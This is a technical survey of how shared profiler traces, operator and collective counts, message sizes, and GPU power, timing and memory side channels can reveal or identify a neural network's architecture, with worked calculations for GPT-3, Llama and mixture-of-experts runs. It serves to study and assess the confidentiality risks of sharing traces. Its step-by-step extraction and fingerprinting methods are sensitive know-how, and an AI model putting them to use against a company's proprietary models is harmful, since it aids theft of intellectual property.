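A replay file can reveal more about a model when it covers more operators. AMD's *Replay a single operation in TraceLens* (2026) describes a tool that extracts an operator's name, shapes, data types and other arguments from a profiler trace, then runs the operator on random data. AMD tells users they can share the resulting files without exposing a model's intellectual property, because the files come from trace metadata and not from model code. That is reasonable for one ordinary matrix multiplication. But the tool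 can also export many operators at once, and a file covering a whole layer would contain the dimensions used in the last section to work out Llama's design.

IREE, an open-source compiler and runtime for machine-learning models, makes recordings that can be replayed to repeat the real computation. According to IREE's *Device replay*, they include the compiled kernels and the data that the program writes to the device. By default, a recording only refers to a large external weights file, but the user can embed the whole file or just the parts that the run reads. The recipient of a recording with embedded weights would get both those weights and the code to run them. By contrast, an ordinary execution trace can be replayed without the original weights or kernels.

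### Editing a trace to make a different model

Predicting how a deeper version of a model would run requires knowing the dependencies between its operations, as well as the operations themselves. *Lumos* (Liang, Kassa and colleagues, 2025) makes such predictions by reconstructing the dependencies missing from PyTorch profiler traces. It matches each kernel to the CPU call that launched it, assumes that kernels in the same queue run one after another, and uses recorded synchronisation events to find where one queue waits for another. In tests with versions of GPT-3 on up to 512 GPUs, the reconstructed graphs reproduced the time per iteration with an average error of 3.3%. An earlier tool, dPRO, had an average error of 14%, mainly because it missed dependencies between queues.

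To predict the speed of a deeper model, Lumos divides the recorded tasks into layers, copies some of the layers and connects the copies in the same pattern as the originals. For a wider model, it changes the dimensions of the affected tensors and estimates new running times for the matrix multiplications and communication steps. From a trace of a 15-billion-parameter model with 48 layers and a width of 6,144, the researchers predicted the iteration times of models with 64 and 96 layers, and of models with widths of 9,216 and 12,288. They then trained all four and report that the predictions closely matched the measured times, though they give no average error.

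This is good evidence that a trace preserves layer boundaries well enough for someone to find, copy and resize the layers. It is weaker evidence about an unknown model, because the researchers worked with NVIDIA's open GPT-3 code and made assumptions about where new layers belong. They note that most large language models share the transformer design, so the same assumptions should often hold. An unusual architecture would be harder to edit.

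The edited graph also falls short of a working model. Lumos infers the graph's links from task order and synchronisation events, so they can include false connections of the kind Yoo and colleagues describe. The graph shows which tasks must wait for which, but not necessarily which numbers each task uses. This is enough to predict timing, which is Lumos's only purpose.

Yoo and colleagues' tool, Flint, avoids this problem by starting from PyTorch's compiler graph, in which each node contains a function and links to the nodes that supply its arguments. PyTorch can run this graph as a program. A Flint trace might therefore be easier to turn back into a working model than a recorded trace, depending on how many of the arguments the conversion to Chakra preserves.

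### Networks recovered from compiled programs

Security researchers have rebuilt working networks from compiled programs using a much more detailed kind of trace. Compilers such as TVM and Glow can turn a model into a standalone program, often for a phone or another small device. The program contains machine code instead of named operators, but it also includes the weights because it needs them to run.

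*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2022) presents BTD, a tool that recovers the whole model from its compiled program. A neural network first predicts which operator each piece of machine code carries out. BTD then runs the program on any valid input and connects two operators when one reads from the memory address where the other wrote. It also records the instructions the processor executes, analyses them to work out each operator's dimensions, and copies the weights from memory. An instruction trace of one convolution can reach hundreds of gigabytes, so BTD normally analyses only part of it.

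BTD correctly recovered the model from 59 of 65 programs, and Liu and colleagues say an experienced user could quickly fix three of the other six. For the largest network, VGG16, BTD got fewer than 0.1% of the 138 million parameters wrong in one compiler's version and none in another's. The researchers also ran a test that replay lacks, in which they recompiled the recovered models and compared their outputs with the originals' on 100 images, or on 50 made-up inputs for a text model. The outputs matched for every model except some versions of ResNet18. In the case that was hardest to fix, BTD misread the memory layout of one convolution and so failed to recover about 73,000 of the network's 11.7 million parameters.

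The first stage of BTD may be less reliable than these results suggest. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *NeuroDeX* that 57.9% of BTD's training examples for TVM and 18.3% of those for Glow also appeared in the test set. When they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, it correctly identified only 55% to 80% of operators on average, depending on the compiler version and settings.

Their own tool, NeuroDeX, uses GPT-4o to read the code. It identified about 99% of operators in TVM programs and 98% in Glow programs. GPT-4o is now old, so a current language model might do better. After the researchers corrected the remaining errors, all 88 recovered models with ordinary weights matched the originals. The other eight programs were quantised, meaning they stored their weights as low-precision integers. For these, the recovered models gave the same top answer as the originals 72% of the time.

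Both tools have worked only on small networks, mostly for images, that run on a CPU. Liu and colleagues did not attempt GPU programs because the tools for taking them apart were too immature. When Li and colleagues corrected BTD's misidentified operators by hand, the rest of its method recovered every model they tried. This matters for execution traces because a full trace already contains most of the operator names, connections and dimensions that BTD has to work out from machine code. However, the recipient of a trace cannot copy the weights from the program, as BTD does.

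## How much survives when names and tensor shapes are removed?

A sender might delete every operator name and tensor shape before sharing a trace. The recipient could then no longer read off a layer's dimensions, as they could in the Llama 3 8B example. But the trace might still contain the number of operators of each kind, the sizes of the messages between GPUs, the amount of arithmetic, the timings and the links between operators. For an ordinary transformer, the operator counts alone often reveal the number of layers. Finding the width is harder and usually requires combining two of the remaining fields.

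### Counting operators

Sridharan and colleagues published operator counts per GPU for 15 training runs, grouped into broad kinds such as matrix multiplication and attention. They used the counts to describe performance and drew no conclusions about architecture, so the calculations below are not theirs.

The calculation that gave GPT-3's depth works for any standard dense transformer. With L layers and M microbatches, there are 2ML attention kernels, half of them in the backward pass. Each layer has 12 matrix multiplications per microbatch, because each of the four in the forward pass needs two more in the backward pass: one to calculate the change to the weights and one to pass the gradient back to the previous step. The output vocabulary matrix, or output layer, adds three. So:

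attention kernels = 2ML

matrix multiplications = M(12L + 3)

Six times the first count is 12ML. Subtracting this from the second count leaves 3M, which gives the number of microbatches and then the number of layers. Four of the runs contain a whole model on each GPU or an equal slice of every layer, and all four give whole numbers:

| Run | Attention kernels | Matrix multiplications | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
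| GPT-3 175B, tensor parallelism on 32 GPUs | 6,144 | 36,960 | 32 | 96 |
| GPT-3 5B, tensor parallelism on 8 GPUs | 6,144 | 37,248 | 128 | 24 |
| GPT-3 5B, sharded data parallelism on 8 GPUs | 768 | 4,656 | 16 | 24 |
| "Llama3 70B", tensor parallelism on 8 GPUs | 8,192 | 49,536 | 128 | 32 |

The two GPT-3 5B runs agree with each other although their raw counts differ by a factor of eight. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (Man, Park and colleagues, 2025) also supports the microbatch figure for GPT-3 175B. The paper describes STAGE, a tool that generates artificial traces, and compares them with largely the same real runs. It lists a GPT-3 175B run with exactly the same total numbers of computation and communication operations, and gives its batch size as 32.

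The Llama run is still the exception. It has 32 layers instead of the published 80, but 80 layers would require 51.2 microbatches, which is impossible because the count must be a whole number. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains the difference, but the message sizes and timings discussed below provide some evidence.

The formulas assume standard layers and a standard training run. Software that recalculates intermediate results to save memory would add ML attention kernels and 4ML multiplications. The subtraction would then give a negative number, so the recipient would at least notice that something was wrong.

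### Where the two counts fail

Pipeline parallelism can defeat this method. When Sridharan and colleagues split GPT-3 5B into eight pipeline stages, the GPU whose kernels they counted ran 768 attention kernels and 4,608 matrix multiplications. The second number is exactly six times the first, so this GPU evidently did not hold the output layer, which would have added three multiplications per microbatch. Without those, both counts give only the product of microbatches and layers, ML = 384. That could mean 3 layers and 128 microbatches, 24 layers and 16 microbatches, or any of 14 other pairs.

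The number of point-to-point messages can narrow this down, because in the other pipeline runs it is close to the number of microbatches. GPT-3 175B on 64 GPUs, for instance, has 67 messages, and its published depth implies 64 microbatches. The same GPU as before recorded 136 messages, and the closest possible number of microbatches is 128, which again gives three layers per stage and 24 in all. But this pattern comes from one set of traces, and different software might record each send and receive separately, doubling the count. The recipient also needs to know the number of stages and that each has the same number of layers.

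### Collectives alone

Deleting the labels on computation would not necessarily hide the depth, because Chakra records the type of each collective in a separate field. Under the form of tensor parallelism in the two GPT-3 runs in the table, the counts fit these formulas exactly:

all-gathers = M(6L + 3)

reduce-scatters = M(4L + 1)

The GPT-3 175B run had 18,528 all-gathers and 12,320 reduce-scatters. Twice the number of all-gathers minus three times the number of reduce-scatters is 96, which equals 3M, so M is again 32 and L is again 96. Sharded data parallelism produces M(2L + 1) all-gathers and M(L + 1) reduce-scatters, because the GPUs gather each layer's weights once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, then combine its gradients once. GPT-3 5B had 784 all-gathers and 400 reduce-scatters, which gives 16 microbatches and 24 layers.

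A log that records only communication can therefore reveal how many layers a model has. MLCommons' *Chakra comes of age* (2026) lists communication patterns among the performance information that traces are meant to share. A sender who kept only this part of the trace, perhaps to help a network switch maker, would still disclose the number of layers.

The same can happen when a model is answering queries. Some services process the prompt on one GPU and generate the answer on another, so the first GPU must send the second the keys and values that attention calculated in every layer. Sridharan and colleagues recorded this for Llama 3 8B and found a separate transfer for each of its 32 layers.

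### Signs of a mixture-of-experts model

All-to-all steps separate the mixture-of-experts language models in the table from the dense ones. The five mixture-of-experts runs have between 512 and 1,728 of these steps per GPU, and the eight dense runs have none. DLRM, a recommendation model, also has ten, but its lack of attention kernels distinguishes it from the language models.

This test could produce both false negatives and false positives. A mixture-of-experts model that keeps all its experts on every GPU doesn't need to send tokens to other GPUs. A dense model can use all-to-all steps when its software changes how a tensor is divided, and Man and colleagues include such a case in their examples. They also note that NVIDIA's communication library carries out an all-to-all as many separate sends and receives, which someone reading a low-level record could easily mistake for pipeline messages.

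When a trace contains all-to-all steps, counting them can help reveal the model's design. DeepSeek-MoE ran on eight GPUs with a batch of 128 texts, so each GPU processed 16 microbatches of one text each. Given this, its 896 attention kernels imply 28 layers. A layer with experts should need four all-to-all steps per microbatch: one to send the tokens out, one to bring the results back, and two more for the gradients. The trace has 1,728, which is 4 × 16 × 27. This fits a model in which 27 of the 28 layers have experts, as in DeepSeek's published design, where the first layer has none.

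The number of matrix multiplications suggests how many experts the model has. There were 27,456, or 1,716 per microbatch. Subtracting 3 for the output layer and 12 for the ordinary layer leaves 1,701, which is 63 for each of the other 27 layers, including 21 in the forward pass. Of those 21, attention accounts for two, the router that chooses the experts for one, and an expert shared by all tokens for two. The remaining 16 are enough for eight experts with two multiplications each. Eight experts on each of eight GPUs makes 64, which matches the published number. This is a good fit but isn't proof, because other combinations could produce the same total. Software that processes several experts in one kernel would also hide the number.

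The Mixtral 8x22B run shows how a wrong assumption about kernels per layer can spoil an estimate of the number of layers. The run has 896 attention kernels and 896 all-to-all steps. Man and colleagues give the batch size as 32, and the run had eight groups of four GPUs, so each group probably processed four microbatches. With the published 56 layers, that makes four attention kernels and four all-to-all steps per layer for each microbatch. The count of 3,596 matrix multiplications supports this, since it divides evenly by four but not by eight. Neither paper explains why there are four attention kernels per layer instead of the usual two. A recipient who assumed two would also infer only two all-to-all steps per layer and, even knowing there were four microbatches, would estimate 112 layers, twice the true number.

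### Message sizes

Message sizes give information about a model's width that counts don't. Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs exchange the list of numbers that represents each token, so a full message contains tokens × width numbers. Man and colleagues report the total volume for each kind of collective. In the tensor-parallel run of GPT-3 5B, dividing that volume by the number of operations gives 8,388,608 for each reduce-scatter and 1,048,576 for each all-gather. The second figure is exactly an eighth of the first because it covers only one GPU's portion. The two sizes would therefore reveal that each group had eight GPUs, even if the sender removed the list of GPUs in each group.

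It is unclear whether the figure 8,388,608 counts bytes or numbers. Man and colleagues label the volumes as megabytes, so if each number took two bytes, the message would contain about 4.2 million numbers. The sharded run of the same model suggests otherwise. In that run, the reduce-scatters in each microbatch together carry one gradient for every weight, and they add up to 5,048 million. At two bytes per number, the model would have only 2.5 billion weights. Its label, "5B", fits if the table counts numbers, or if each number took one byte. A recipient who accepted the megabyte label and assumed two bytes per number would therefore estimate the model at half its size.

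If 8,388,608 is a count of numbers, it could be a width of 2,048 with 4,096 tokens, a width of 4,096 with 2,048 tokens, or a width of 8,192 with 1,024 tokens. A standard GPT layer has about 12 × width² weights, so 24 layers would have 1.2 billion, 4.8 billion or 19.3 billion. Only the second is close to the total of 5 billion, which implies texts of 2,048 tokens. NVIDIA's *Performance summary* lists the same length for its GPT-3 175B benchmark.

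The same method does not resolve the Llama puzzle. On 16 GPUs, the run labelled Llama 3 70B sent 33,554,432 numbers per microbatch from one pipeline stage to the next. That count fits both the real 70B model's width of 8,192 with texts of 4,096 tokens and a width of 4,096 with texts of 8,192 tokens. Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. NVIDIA's benchmarks use 8,192 tokens for both Llama models, which favours the smaller one, but a benchmark's usual setting is weak evidence about a particular run.

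### The amount of arithmetic

Chakra's compute nodes can also contain the number of arithmetic operations each operator performs, which is useful for predicting speed on other hardware. A reader can work out a layer's proportions from these counts, even without tensor shapes. Multiplying by a weight matrix takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight and token. All four matrices in a layer process the same number of tokens, so the ratios between their operation counts equal the ratios between their numbers of weights.

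In Llama 3 8B, the four multiplications have a ratio of 1.5 : 1 : 7 : 3.5. If the second is the attention output matrix and is square, as it usually is, the first would be one part queries and half a part keys and values. That suggests grouped-query attention with four query heads for each key and value head. The third is twice the size of the fourth, which suggests a gated feed-forward block with an inner dimension 3.5 times the width. GPT-3's layers, which have full-sized keys and values and no gate, have a ratio of 3 : 1 : 4 : 4. Llama 3 70B has a ratio of 1.25 : 1 : 7 : 3.5, so this field alone could tell the two Llama models apart.

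The ratios don't give the width. With 8,192 tokens, Llama 3 8B's attention output matrix takes 274,877,906,944 operations. A matrix twice as wide and twice as tall takes the same number with 2,048 tokens. Here the message size helps, because the two fields combine tokens and width differently:

arithmetic ÷ message size = (2 × tokens × width²) ÷ (tokens × width) = 2 × width

For Llama 3 8B, the message contains 33,554,432 numbers and the result is 8,192, twice the correct width. The recipient needs both fields to work out the exact width, and must also account for any division of the layer across GPUs. The ratios then give all the other matrix dimensions, including the vocabulary size.

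A trace from a single GPU has no messages between GPUs, but the attention operator can be used instead. Its arithmetic grows with the square of the number of tokens, so comparing it with the arithmetic for the output matrix gives the ratio of tokens to width. This ratio could be wrong by a factor of two, because some tools count the full attention calculation and others leave out the half that the model skips when tokens may not attend to later ones.

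The number of attention heads remains hidden, as it does when only the matrix sizes are known. The choice of activation function also has almost no effect on the totals.

### Durations

Durations are a much rougher guide to size, because they depend on how well each operator suits the hardware. Man and colleagues timed GPT-3 5B divided across eight GPUs in three ways. Each GPU did about an eighth of the arithmetic in every case, but its matrix multiplications took 1,308 milliseconds under pipeline parallelism, 1,834 under sharded data parallelism and 2,187 under tensor parallelism. Someone who assumed a constant speed could overestimate the work by two-thirds or underestimate it by 40%. Durations are even less reliable for very short kernels, because part of the time is fixed overhead. In Sridharan and colleagues' Mixtral 8x22B trace, most compute kernels took 2 to 100 microseconds.

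The durations of collectives may reflect the network more than the model. When Sridharan and colleagues ran Mixtral 8x22B on a network with a quarter of the bandwidth, all-to-all steps took about 4.1 times as long and all-gathers 4.4 times as long.

Durations are more useful for choosing between a few possibilities that are far apart, as in the Llama puzzle. Man and colleagues timed both the "Llama 3 70B" run and GPT-3 5B with tensor parallelism on eight GPUs and a batch of 128, so the two are comparable. The amount of arithmetic in attention is proportional to layers × tokens² × width. The table compares the two runs, assuming 32 layers in both.

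| | Attention, relative to GPT-3 5B | Matrix multiplications, relative to GPT-3 5B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected with the 70B model's dimensions and 4,096 tokens | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Expected with the 8B model's dimensions and 8,192 tokens | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Measured time | 24.3 | 5.6 |

Both measurements are close to the second row and differ from the first by about a factor of two. So the trace labelled Llama 3 70B probably came from a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B. Removing 48 layers from the 70B model would explain the depth but not these times. The mismatch could have an innocent explanation that neither paper mentions. But even without tensor shapes, the counts, message sizes and durations were enough to cast doubt on the label.

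A recipient could also guess an architecture and check whether it would produce the observed figures. STAGE was built for hardware design, but it makes such guesses quick to check. Man and colleagues used it to generate a trace of Llama 3.1 70B running on 32 GPUs in 37 seconds of CPU time, whereas recording one took about 47 GPU-minutes. In their tests, the total communication volume differed from the real runs by at most 3%. Predicted computing times were off by 4.25% on average and 15% at worst, but the predictions relied on a library of timings from real hardware, so a recipient without timings from the sender's hardware would probably do worse.

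### The bare graph

If the sender also removes every number and label, only anonymous nodes and the links between them remain. The model's depth may still be visible as a pattern that repeats along the graph. A skip connection appears as a link that bypasses a block, and several experts on one GPU appear as parallel branches that later rejoin.

In principle, the graph can distinguish layers from microbatches on a pipeline stage, which the counts could not. Layers depend on each other, so they form a chain. Microbatches don't need each other's results until the software adds up their gradients, so they should form parallel chains. A recipient could then count the layers and the microbatches. In recorded graphs, however, links that show only the order of execution can join the microbatches into one long sequence.

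Without names and tensor shapes, a graph does not show how wide the model is. STAGE relies on this when it builds a graph with symbols in place of dimensions and fills in the numbers at the end, so one structure can serve for many models. A bare graph of Llama 3 8B would fit a version half as wide equally well. Activation functions would also be hard to tell apart, since each may be a single node with one input and one output. The type of normalisation is easier to identify if the software breaks it into small steps, because layer normalisation subtracts an average and RMS normalisation does not.

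For a company with a new design, the graph may nevertheless be the most sensitive of these fields. The formulas for counts and arithmetic work because the recipient knows what a transformer layer looks like. They would not know how many multiplications to expect from an unfamiliar kind of layer. Reading the graph doesn't require that knowledge, so the recipient could still find an unusual arrangement of branches, although its purpose might not be obvious.

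## Can a known model be recognised from coarse measurements?

Identifying a model from a list of candidates is much easier than working out an unknown architecture. The observer first measures each candidate as it runs and trains a classifier, a program that learns which measurements go with which model. When the observer measures an unknown model, the classifier picks the best match on the list. The measurements can be far coarser than an execution trace. Researchers have identified models from kernel totals, a GPU's power use and temperature, and how long another program had to wait for the same GPU.

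### Kernel totals

In *InferNet*, Anwar, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used an NVIDIA profiler in a mode that discards the order of events. For each kernel, it prints only the number of calls, the total time, and the average, shortest and longest call times. They collected 20 of these summaries per candidate model on each of two GPUs, and report 100% accuracy across 90 candidates, 60 from PyTorch and 30 from TensorFlow. By their count, 24 models appear in both frameworks, so there are about 66 different architectures. Most are image models, and the language models, such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, are small by current standards.

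The method works because NVIDIA's libraries choose different kernels for layers of different types and sizes. The classifier reached nearly 100% accuracy on the PyTorch models with only three numbers from the table: the total and average times of one matrix multiplication kernel, and the total time of a kernel that adds up partial results. In *EZClone* (Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023), an earlier version of the study, three numbers were also enough to tell 36 image models apart, but they came from other kernels.

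Retraining a model for a new task did not hide it. Anwar and colleagues built their reference set from 56 image models that sort pictures into 1,000 categories, then tested the classifier on versions with only 10 categories. It identified all of them. It also recognised versions with half their weights pruned (set to zero), but this result is weaker than it sounds because, as Weiss and colleagues explain, PyTorch doesn't skip pruned weights, so the GPU does the same work as before.

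An attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the profiler. Weiss and colleagues call the need for administrator rights the biggest drawback, although a customer who runs a vendor's model on their own machine has those rights. Anwar and colleagues say some cloud platforms let ordinary users run the profiler, but they don't claim this is generally true. They gave the models one blank input at a time, whereas a busy service processes many requests of different lengths together, which would change the timings and perhaps the choice of kernels.

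### Power and temperature

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used the power and temperature readings that NVIDIA's standard tools show to ordinary users, so they needed no profiler. They took readings seven times a second for two minutes on an NVIDIA A40. The sensors cover the whole GPU, so dividing it between customers does not separate one customer's readings from another's. NVIDIA advised switching the readings off for sensitive work.

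The researchers first identified a model's family, which mostly meant the organisation that made it. Average accuracy was 89% for eight language models and 84.75% for eight image models. Four of the language models belonged to the T5 family, so a classifier that always predicted "T5" would have scored 50%.

They then report 100% accuracy in finding the number of layers or attention heads within a family. The classifier did this by choosing between a few known models, not by reconstructing an unknown one. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, so identifying the number of heads was the same as identifying the model. The classifier would have given one of those four numbers for a T5 model with 20 heads. In the Meta family, it only had to choose between a model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers and one with 24 of each.

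Accuracy changed little when the researchers ran other work on the GPU at the same time. But they let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, so the classifier may have learned partly from how quickly a cool GPU warms up. They expect that an observer of a continuously running service could skip the cooling. However, a GPU that is already hot would not show the same temperature rise, so at least the temperature readings might be less useful.

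Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. To help operators manage a university computing cluster, they published 3,430 labelled training jobs from it, covering 26 versions of ten neural networks. Their classifiers received 60 seconds of seven GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use. The best one identified the network 93.02% of the time from the middle of a job, but the same method was right 81.80% of the time on the first minute. The researchers suggest this is because programs spend that minute loading and preparing data, which looks similar for every model.

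The classifier might score below 93.02% on jobs it has never seen. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, and each GPU produced its own series of readings. The training and test sets contain almost exactly 80% and 20% of the series, which suggests that the researchers split the data by series rather than by job. If so, the classifier could have been trained on one GPU's readings and tested on a nearly identical series from the same job.

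The full MIT dataset is public. It contains over two million traces of computing jobs, according to *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025). Tang and colleagues say its publishers removed or anonymised all identifiable data. That protects the users, but Tang and colleagues' classifiers can still identify a model from the remaining readings.

### Waiting times on a shared GPU

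When two programs share an NVIDIA GPU, they normally take turns of up to about two milliseconds. An observer can run a small program and measure how long it waits for the other program's turn to end. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues used these waits to identify which of 20 known image models another user was training. The observer needed only permission to run a program on the same GPU.

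Kim and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy. Take VGG-16, one of the 20 models. Precision is the share of the observer's "VGG-16" answers that are right. Recall is the share of actual VGG-16 runs that the observer labels as VGG-16. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. With 20 equally common models, an observer who always answered "VGG-16" would have 100% recall for that model but only 5% precision, which gives an F1 score of 9.5%.

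The F1 score averaged 94.40% across three generations of GPU. It was nearly as high when the victim trained on images that the observer had not used for the reference measurements (94.00%) as when the images were the same (94.80%). Running one to three other programs on the GPU in the background lowered the average to 73.74%, with a worst case of 50.16%. Even the worst case is far better than guessing among 20 models, but the observer would be wrong about half the time.

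Kim and colleagues say their method would fail if the GPU's owner used Multi-Instance GPU, an NVIDIA feature that divides a chip into separate partitions. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a different delay that does cross those partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The GH200 moves frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's, and activity in one partition can delay these moves in another. Although the delays reveal only coarse information, they were enough to identify which of 20 language models was running, with up to 94% accuracy. NVIDIA replied that the leak is coarse-grained and that it does not consider it a security issue.

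### When the reference measurements do not match

The highest scores come from tests in which the observer built the reference set under the same conditions as the attack. Three of the studies also changed the conditions:

| Study | What changed | Score in matching conditions | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | GPU model | 100% | 71–75% |
| Anwar and colleagues | Software framework | 100% | 58–64% |
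| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Cloud provider | 94% | 72% |
| Kim and colleagues | Number of background programs | 86% (F1) | 68% (F1) |

The table shows InferNet's best results among seven kinds of classifier. On a single GPU, five of the seven identified every model in the test from the same 25 kernel features. On the other GPU, those five scored from 28% to 75%. An observer with only one type of GPU could not have known which classifier to trust, so 75% is an optimistic estimate. Both GPUs also belonged to the same NVIDIA generation, and a newer generation might use more unfamiliar kernels. The model's family was easier to recognise than the exact model, and the classifier that did best across GPUs named the right family about 96% of the time.

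In the cloud provider test, Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the burst of activity that occurs while a model loads. An observer would therefore have to be watching while the model loads, and would probably learn less from a service that had already loaded its model.

An observer can avoid much of this loss by measuring the candidates in more settings. A classifier trained on PyTorch or TensorFlow alone did badly on the other because the two use largely different kernels. When Anwar and colleagues trained it on both, accuracy returned to 100%. New references are also quick to record, since most of their classifiers needed only one profile per candidate, which takes a minute or two.

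### What a closed list leaves out

Classifiers like these always return a name from the list. Suppose an observer measures 100 jobs, of which 20 run listed models and 80 run models the observer has never seen. A classifier that is perfect on its list would label the 20 correctly but also give each of the other 80 a listed name, so four out of five labels would be wrong. The observer could set the classifier to reject poor matches, but none of these studies appears to have tested how well that works on unlisted models.

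A measurement can identify every model on a closed list without containing enough information to reconstruct their architectures, because telling 60 models apart takes only a few numbers that differ between them. For example, a parameter count of 8,030,261,248 would immediately suggest Llama 3 8B to someone with a list of published models, but someone who had never heard of Llama could not work back from that total to 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Likewise, the three kernel timings in InferNet lead to a full architecture only if someone has already written that architecture down.

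Weiss and colleagues describe a trade-off between identification and reconstruction. A correct identification gives the exact architecture, whereas reconstruction can handle an unlisted model but usually gets some details wrong. Reconstruction also needs a record that preserves order. In the same paper, they propose a parser that would read a detailed trace from PyTorch's profiler and write PyTorch code for the network, without needing a list of candidates.

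A classifier can still recognise broad categories when a model is missing from its list, even though it cannot name the model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 with an external probe. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. This is possible because any training run has a backward pass and a weight update, which inference lacks. Similarly, a classifier might well label an unlisted ResNet variant as another ResNet, which would be wrong but still a useful hint.

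### Products built on public models

Identification is a more serious threat to a company that has built its product on a public model, because that model is likely to be on the observer's list of candidates. Weiss and colleagues argue that AI providers have good reason to use the best published architectures instead of designing their own. This is convincing for a small company that fine-tunes an open model, but less so for a large laboratory with its own research team.

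If the original model's weights are public, an observer who recognises it can download them as well as learning its architecture, and then lacks only the company's changes. Nazaraliyev and colleagues add that the name of a specialised model can reveal what a system is for, and that an attacker can look up the model's known weaknesses. Some services send different kinds of question to different models, so knowing which model ran can reveal something about the user's question.

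Fine-tuning that keeps a model's structure also keeps its kernels, so the classifier can't tell two companies' fine-tuned versions of the same open model apart.

### Sharing a summary in place of the trace

A company might send a hardware vendor a table of its slowest kernels instead of an execution trace. If the table has names, call counts and times, it contains the kind of information that Anwar and colleagues used. The vendor would have an easier task than most attackers because it doesn't need to measure anything secretly, the company has probably said which GPU it used, and the kernel names help identify the framework. A vendor with the same equipment could run each likely public model once and compare the results with the table.

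Deleting a few revealing rows would probably not stop a model from being recognised, since the two versions of the study relied on different kernels. Leaving out all the kernels would help more. When Anwar and colleagues gave their classifiers only summary figures for measurements such as clock speed, temperature and power, the best one identified 61.3% of the runs, compared with 1.7% for random guessing among the 60 models. The researchers suspect that the summary figures partly reflect the conditions of a particular run, so the score might be lower on another day.

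A company whose design isn't on any list of known models also has reason to be careful with the table. If the table covers a complete training step of a standard transformer, its kernel names and call counts can be enough to work out the number of layers, as they were for GPT-3.

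## Can side channels reconstruct an architecture nobody has seen?

Researchers have used measurements of memory traffic, cache activity, magnetic fields and the timing of single instructions to reconstruct networks that were not on any list of candidates. The observer still has to train on known networks, but learns to recognise individual operators instead of whole models, and can then piece together an unfamiliar design. Most of the targets were small image networks running on one chip, so these results are weaker evidence about large language models.

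### From a noisy signal to a network

Most of these attacks follow the same steps. The attacker measures something that changes as the model runs, works out which operators ran and in what order, estimates their sizes, and discards any combination that could not form a working network. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), later published as DeepSniffer, gives a clear example. The attacker owns a device that contains the model, such as the computer in a self-driving car, and monitors the GPU's connections to its memory and to the CPU. The attacker sees which memory addresses the GPU reads and writes, and the attack would work even if the data were secret.

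The first difficulty is the number of kernels. A single convolution can take more than ten, and a typical network has 65 to 1,500. Hu and colleagues calculated six numbers for each kernel, including its duration, the amount of data it read and wrote, and how far back in the sequence its input was produced. When they tried to identify each kernel from its own numbers alone, they got about 30% wrong, because normalisation steps, activation functions and parts of convolutions look much alike.

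The researchers reduced the errors with a technique from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding words to work out an unclear one. The layers of a network also tend to follow patterns. For example, normalisation or an activation function often follows a convolution, but another linear step rarely does. On complex networks, using this context cut the error from about 50% to 10.4%. The error is the number of layers that someone would have to add, remove or change to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true number of layers.

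Hu and colleagues trained their classifier on randomly generated networks and then tested it on published ones:

| Network | Error in the layer sequence |
|---|---|
| VGG19 | 1.7% |
| VGG16 | 2.0% |
| ResNet34 | 4.0% |
| ResNet101 | 6.7% |
| ResNet152 | 6.8% |
| Inception | 11.7% |
| NASNet-Large | 13.2% |

NASNet is the most relevant of these because a search program designed its building blocks, so it follows human design habits less closely than the others. Its reconstruction needs about one correction for every eight layers. In ResNet34, the classifier identified all the convolutions and additions correctly, and its few mistakes involved normalisation and activation functions.

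Hu and colleagues identified connections by looking for layers that read from an address where an earlier layer had written. During inference, the GPU only reads the weights, but it writes each layer's results and then reads them back, so a read after a write shows that one layer's output became another's input. The attacker now has a list of operators, their order and the links between them, which is a rough execution trace. Someone who receives a real trace already has this information, without the errors.

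The researchers estimated the sizes of layers' inputs and outputs from the amount of memory traffic. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, read more than 98% of its input from main memory instead of the GPU's cache, so the traffic was almost equal to the size of the input. The researchers could then work outwards from each ReLU to size the surrounding layers, because one layer's output has to fit the next layer's input. Their estimates were up to 98% accurate for most kinds of layer.

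Knowing those sizes still leaves some of a convolution's settings open. For an image of a given width, the output width is:

output = ⌊(input + 2 × padding − filter) ÷ stride⌋ + 1

Here "filter" means the filter's width, the stride is how far it moves each time, the padding is the border added around the image, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the input is 224 pixels wide and the output is 112, the filter could be 7 wide with padding of 3 and a stride of 2, or 3 wide with padding of 1 and the same stride. When Hu and colleagues reconstructed ResNet18, they similarly ended up with several possible versions, even after assuming common filter widths and strides.

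### Making the estimates fit together

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, handled inconsistent sizes more systematically. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable, where the magnetic field changes with the current the GPU draws. One classifier turned the signal into a sequence of operators, and others estimated each layer's settings separately. The researchers then searched for the whole numbers that would make a valid network while changing the estimates as little as possible:

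minimise Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

Each xᵢ is the corrected value of a first estimate, xᵢ*. For example, one layer might seem to have 126 outputs and the next layer 130 inputs. These numbers have to match, and 128 is the value that changes the two estimates least.

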